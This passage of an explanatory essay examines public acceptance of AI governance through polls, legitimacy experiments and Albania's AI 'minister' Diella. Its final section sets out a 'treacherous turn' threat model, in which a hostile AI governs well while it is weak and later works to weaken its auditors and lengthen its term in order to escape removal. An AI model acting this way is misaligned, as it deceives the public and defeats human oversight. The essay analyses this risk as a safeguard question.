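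The 38 percent result is the best guide to whether people would accept being governed by AI, because it is the only one about making decisions. Those who agreed were a large minority, although agreement rose slightly in each of the three rounds. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* makes this sound like a majority view by reporting that "the global public" thought AI could decide better than its representatives.

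If the 58 and 38 percent figures held for the same people, at least 20 percent would trust a chatbot more than their politicians but not expect AI to make better decisions for them. These views are compatible because people can stop using a chatbot when they dislike its advice, but they can't do the same with a government.

Each round had about 1,000 participants, or roughly fifteen per country, which is too few to show what people in any one country think. Overall, participants trusted chatbots much more than AI companies, which only about 34 percent trusted. An AI that seemed to have no owner might therefore be more popular than one visibly tied to a company.

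An American poll found more support for a much more drastic idea: taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes the survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 from the autumn of 2025. In it, 41 percent supported the proposal and 49 percent opposed it, with more strongly opposed (35 percent) than strongly in favour (21 percent).

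The sponsor was the Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, whose spokesman called the results evidence of "an incredibly dangerous trajectory". An alarming number supports the sponsor's message, but it may still be accurate.

The other answers give more reason for caution. The same poll found that 36 percent would let an AI determine people's rights, including speech and religious practice, and 35 percent would let one control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. These are very different powers, yet support barely changed. Some respondents may have been expressing disgust with existing institutions or answering without much thought. Online polls of young Americans can produce answers that few of them mean, as the one about the Holocaust did. Rasmussen Reports used both telephone and online interviews, which may have reduced this problem without removing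 it.

### Surveys that suggest they would refuse

In the summer of 2026, researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults. Their report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, found that fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Between 45 and 54 percent wanted AI to play no part in decisions of this kind.

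More people would accept AI as an assistant than as the final decision-maker. Thirty-four percent of respondents would let it help with hiring, and 26 percent with parole. About three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to judge people.

The article *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports a similar distinction in the United Kingdom and Japan, where the TrustTracker research team found that people would accept members of parliament getting help from AI but were "deeply resistant" to letting it make democratic decisions. This example is closer to the reform party's case than a loan or a parole hearing because it concerns lawmakers. Such resistance would also be a problem for ministers who had presented the AI's decisions as their own.

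### Why are the answers so far apart?

| Survey | Who answered | What they would accept or agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | People in 70 countries | AI would make better decisions for them than government representatives | 38% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | American likely voters aged 18–39 | An AI controlling most public policy | 41% |
| Rutgers, 2026 | American adults | AI assisting with hiring, with a human making the final decision | 34% |
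| Rutgers, 2026 | American adults | AI deciding alone on hiring, loans, admissions, parole or medical priority | Under 10% |

Differences between countries probably explain part of the gap. In 2021, *European Tech Insights*, a survey by Spain's IE University, asked people in several countries about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. In Spain, 66 percent were in favour, as were 75 percent in China, while 69 percent of Britons and 60 percent of Americans were against. The question was the same everywhere, so its wording can't explain those differences.

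But differences between countries can't explain why the two American surveys disagree. Age may be part of the reason, since Rasmussen Reports polled only people under 40. The difference also appears within the Rutgers survey, where 46 percent were confident that AI would act in the public interest, yet fewer than one in ten would let it approve a loan by itself. People seem to distinguish between trusting a system and letting it make the final decision.

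Answers also depend on what the question compares AI with. When a pollster asks whether AI would do better than politicians, people think about their own politicians. When the question is about parole, they think about a judge or a panel, and perhaps about being the prisoner. The Rutgers researchers also offered a middle option, in which AI assists and a person decides. Without that option, a respondent who would like more AI in government can only support or oppose the whole proposal.

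A question about "public policy" is abstract, but an AI running a government would also decide who gets the next flat and whose benefits stop. Some of the 41 percent might change their minds after their first refusal letter. The reform party has avoided this problem by putting a human signature on every letter.

People's trust in AI may also depend on who is in power. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, after the White House had changed hands, the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. The Rutgers researchers don't show that the change of power caused the reversal, but that explanation fits Pew's finding that Republicans' concern about AI fell over a period when their party returned to power. The reform party's supporters already associate their AI with politicians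 they like.

### Do good results make up for a non-human decision-maker?

Unlike surveys about what people would accept in general, experiments let researchers change one detail at a time. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich had 572 people in Germany each judge one of three arrangements: EU politicians deciding alone, an AI system deciding alone, or the two deciding together.

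Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated politicians working with AI about the same as politicians alone on process and results. They tended to see AI alone as illegitimate by all three measures.

So people doubted even the results of an AI that decided alone. They were judging only a description, though, with no record of cheaper housing or quicker trials. The experiment measured what people expected from an AI government, but the reform party's voters would have lived under one for eighteen months.

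In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman (2023) had people read short stories about decisions that companies made by algorithm, and varied whether the outcomes were good or bad. People saw decisions with good outcomes as more legitimate. Offering an appeal made bad outcomes more acceptable, while notices and impact assessments generally had little effect. But neither a good outcome nor an appeal made a decision seem legitimate if it relied on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as the day of the week or a person's race.

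That gives some support to Hechter's argument, because people cared about fairness as well as results. It also gives the reform party an easy way to protect itself. Human officials could hear appeals against individual decisions, and reverse many of them, while the AI kept control of policy. For example, they could overturn an unfair housing decision without changing who runs the housing ministry.

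Companies are easier to avoid than governments, and nobody in the stories was secretly in charge. Neither experiment shows what people would do if an AI governed alone and well for years, then turned out to have its own aims.

### What happened with Albania's AI minister?

Albania has an office-holder that is openly not human. The government launched Diella in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on its online services platform. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence, to oversee public procurement, according to the European Union's institute for security studies (EUISS, 2025). Diella appears as a woman in traditional Albanian costume.

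Rama's case for Diella was much like Genoa's case for a podestà. Albania has a serious corruption problem, and a machine can't take bribes or give in to threats. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025).

Legally, though, the minister was Rama. In Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, he explains that the president's decree made Diella part of his responsibilities. He gave the avatar some of his speaking time in parliament. In its speech, the avatar said it had been hurt by people calling it unconstitutional. It also argued that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

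Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. In *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, the law firm Akin Gump notes that these criteria are hard to apply to an AI, and that observers therefore see the appointment as symbolic.

#### Who objected, and to what?

In parliament, the split was between government and opposition. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted over Rama's presentation until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The law firm McCarthy Tétrault reports that the government later planned 83 AI assistants for members of parliament, which would take minutes, brief members on sessions they had missed and suggest responses in debates. Rama's Socialists had won the same number of seats, 83 of 140,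 which makes the project look more like a tool for one party than a national institution. Ordinary voters, though, may not have divided as neatly as their representatives.

Most of the critics' objections to Diella, Albania's virtual minister, would apply to a human minister too. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. According to Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, the actor Anila Bisha sued the government for using her face and voice without her consent, an accusation the government rejects. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the phrase "avatar democracy" for a system in which accountability becomes a performance. According to the article, the experiment also seemed remote to Albanians in rural areas with poor internet access.

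The constitutional complaint is the closest to an objection that the minister isn't human, but much of it is about who can be held responsible. Courts can fine or imprison a human minister, and voters can end a minister's career, but none of these would be a punishment for a chatbot.

The most damaging news is that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone, and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony of the minister ending its first year in office amid a corruption scandal.

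The podestà brought his own staff to Genoa, so the clans didn't have to trust each other's judges. Diella's staff, by contrast, already worked for the government. An AI can be free of family ties and still serve whoever writes its instructions, which weakens the claim that it is a neutral outsider.

#### What is Diella doing now?

In mid-November 2026, Diella still had the title of minister. JavaNews' *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports on a government video in which the avatar presented a new centralised public procurement system. The video credits Diella with more than 3 million interactions with citizens since January 2025 and with helping to issue over 160,000 official documents. Since the start of November, people have been able to ask for a service in ordinary language, and the system finds the right form and helps prepare the document.

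Diella's role in tenders is less clear. In August, the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee them. In November, Rama said that everything in procurement would go through Diella, according to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026). This could mean that the system decides who wins a contract or that it stores the paperwork. Rama also announced that month that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella, as 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports.

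Rama himself told the United Nations in September that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer for it, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

So Diella is mostly a test of whether people tolerate an AI with a minister's title, and Albania has tolerated it for more than a year without any sign of the parties uniting against it. Nobody had to decide whether to accept an AI's authority, because Rama kept that authority himself. People who use a chatbot to get a birth certificate haven't agreed to be governed by it. The case does show that openness removes one reason for anger without preventing a partisan fight, and that people may argue more about the politicians behind an AI than about the AI.

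### What if good government is a trick?

The main objection to output legitimacy is that an AI might govern well only while people can still remove it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is too weak to do otherwise and stops once it is strong enough. A misaligned AI that needed voters' support would therefore have good reason to give them benefits such as cheap flats.

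If a hostile AI would govern well to win people's trust, good results are weak evidence of what an AI wants, and may even be a sign of hostility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voter thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is hostile. A hostile AI would take great care to please people, so it has a 95 percent chance of a good first eighteen months. A well-meaning one might be more willing to take unpopular decisions, so its chance is 70 percent. After eighteen good months, the voter's estimate that the AI is hostile should rise to 13 percent. A clumsy hostile AI would give itself away more often. But a voter who feels safer after each good year is assuming that a hostile AI would be less likely to govern well than a well-meaning one.

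How much this should worry people depends on what they think would follow. In the two-group model, a group whose payoff from acquiescing was 6 had a resistance threshold of 71 percent. Suppose that the group now sees a chance *h* that the good times will end and leave it with some much lower payoff *L*. Going along with the government is then worth

6(1 − *h*) + *Lh*.

If the worst the group expects is a bad government, so that *L* is 0, this value drops to 4 when *h* reaches one in three. If the worst it expects is to lose control of its future for good, and it sets *L* at −20, the value drops to 4 when *h* is only one in thirteen. Groups that resist alone and fail face the same danger, which makes failure worse too. With *L* at −20 and *h* at one in thirteen, the threshold falls from 71 to 54 percent.

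A small risk can therefore be a good reason to act, but the optimists' case depends heavily on people taking it seriously. Americans are afraid of AI in general, and 59 percent of those in the Rutgers survey wanted strict regulation because of its potential risks. But people would weigh their fear of what AI might do one day against a government that is doing well now. Even among people who use AI every day, 48 percent said in the same survey that they were worried about it, and they kept using it.

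Turkish voters kept backing Erdoğan's party while it weakened the checks on its power. Many of them may have been satisfied with their lives or seen no danger in those changes. Voters may be no more far-sighted about an AI, though they might be if they find a machine's motives harder to trust than a politician's. The experiments so far haven't tested whether people would accept a successful AI government if there were a small risk that they could never remove it.

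The Genoese gave the podestà a year in office, kept him too weak to stay by force and checked his work before he left, so they didn't have to rely on judging his character. People could treat an AI the same way, accepting its good results as long as a body it had not chosen could switch it off. A patient, hostile AI might agree to those terms and work to escape them later. But that work would leave traces, such as friendlier auditors or a longer term, and voters could object to these without knowing the AI's ultimate goal.

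This rule would have flagged the reform party early. The party was already making itself harder to remove when it replaced the head of the electoral commission. Anyone could have seen that before the leak, but most voters were focused on the price of flats.
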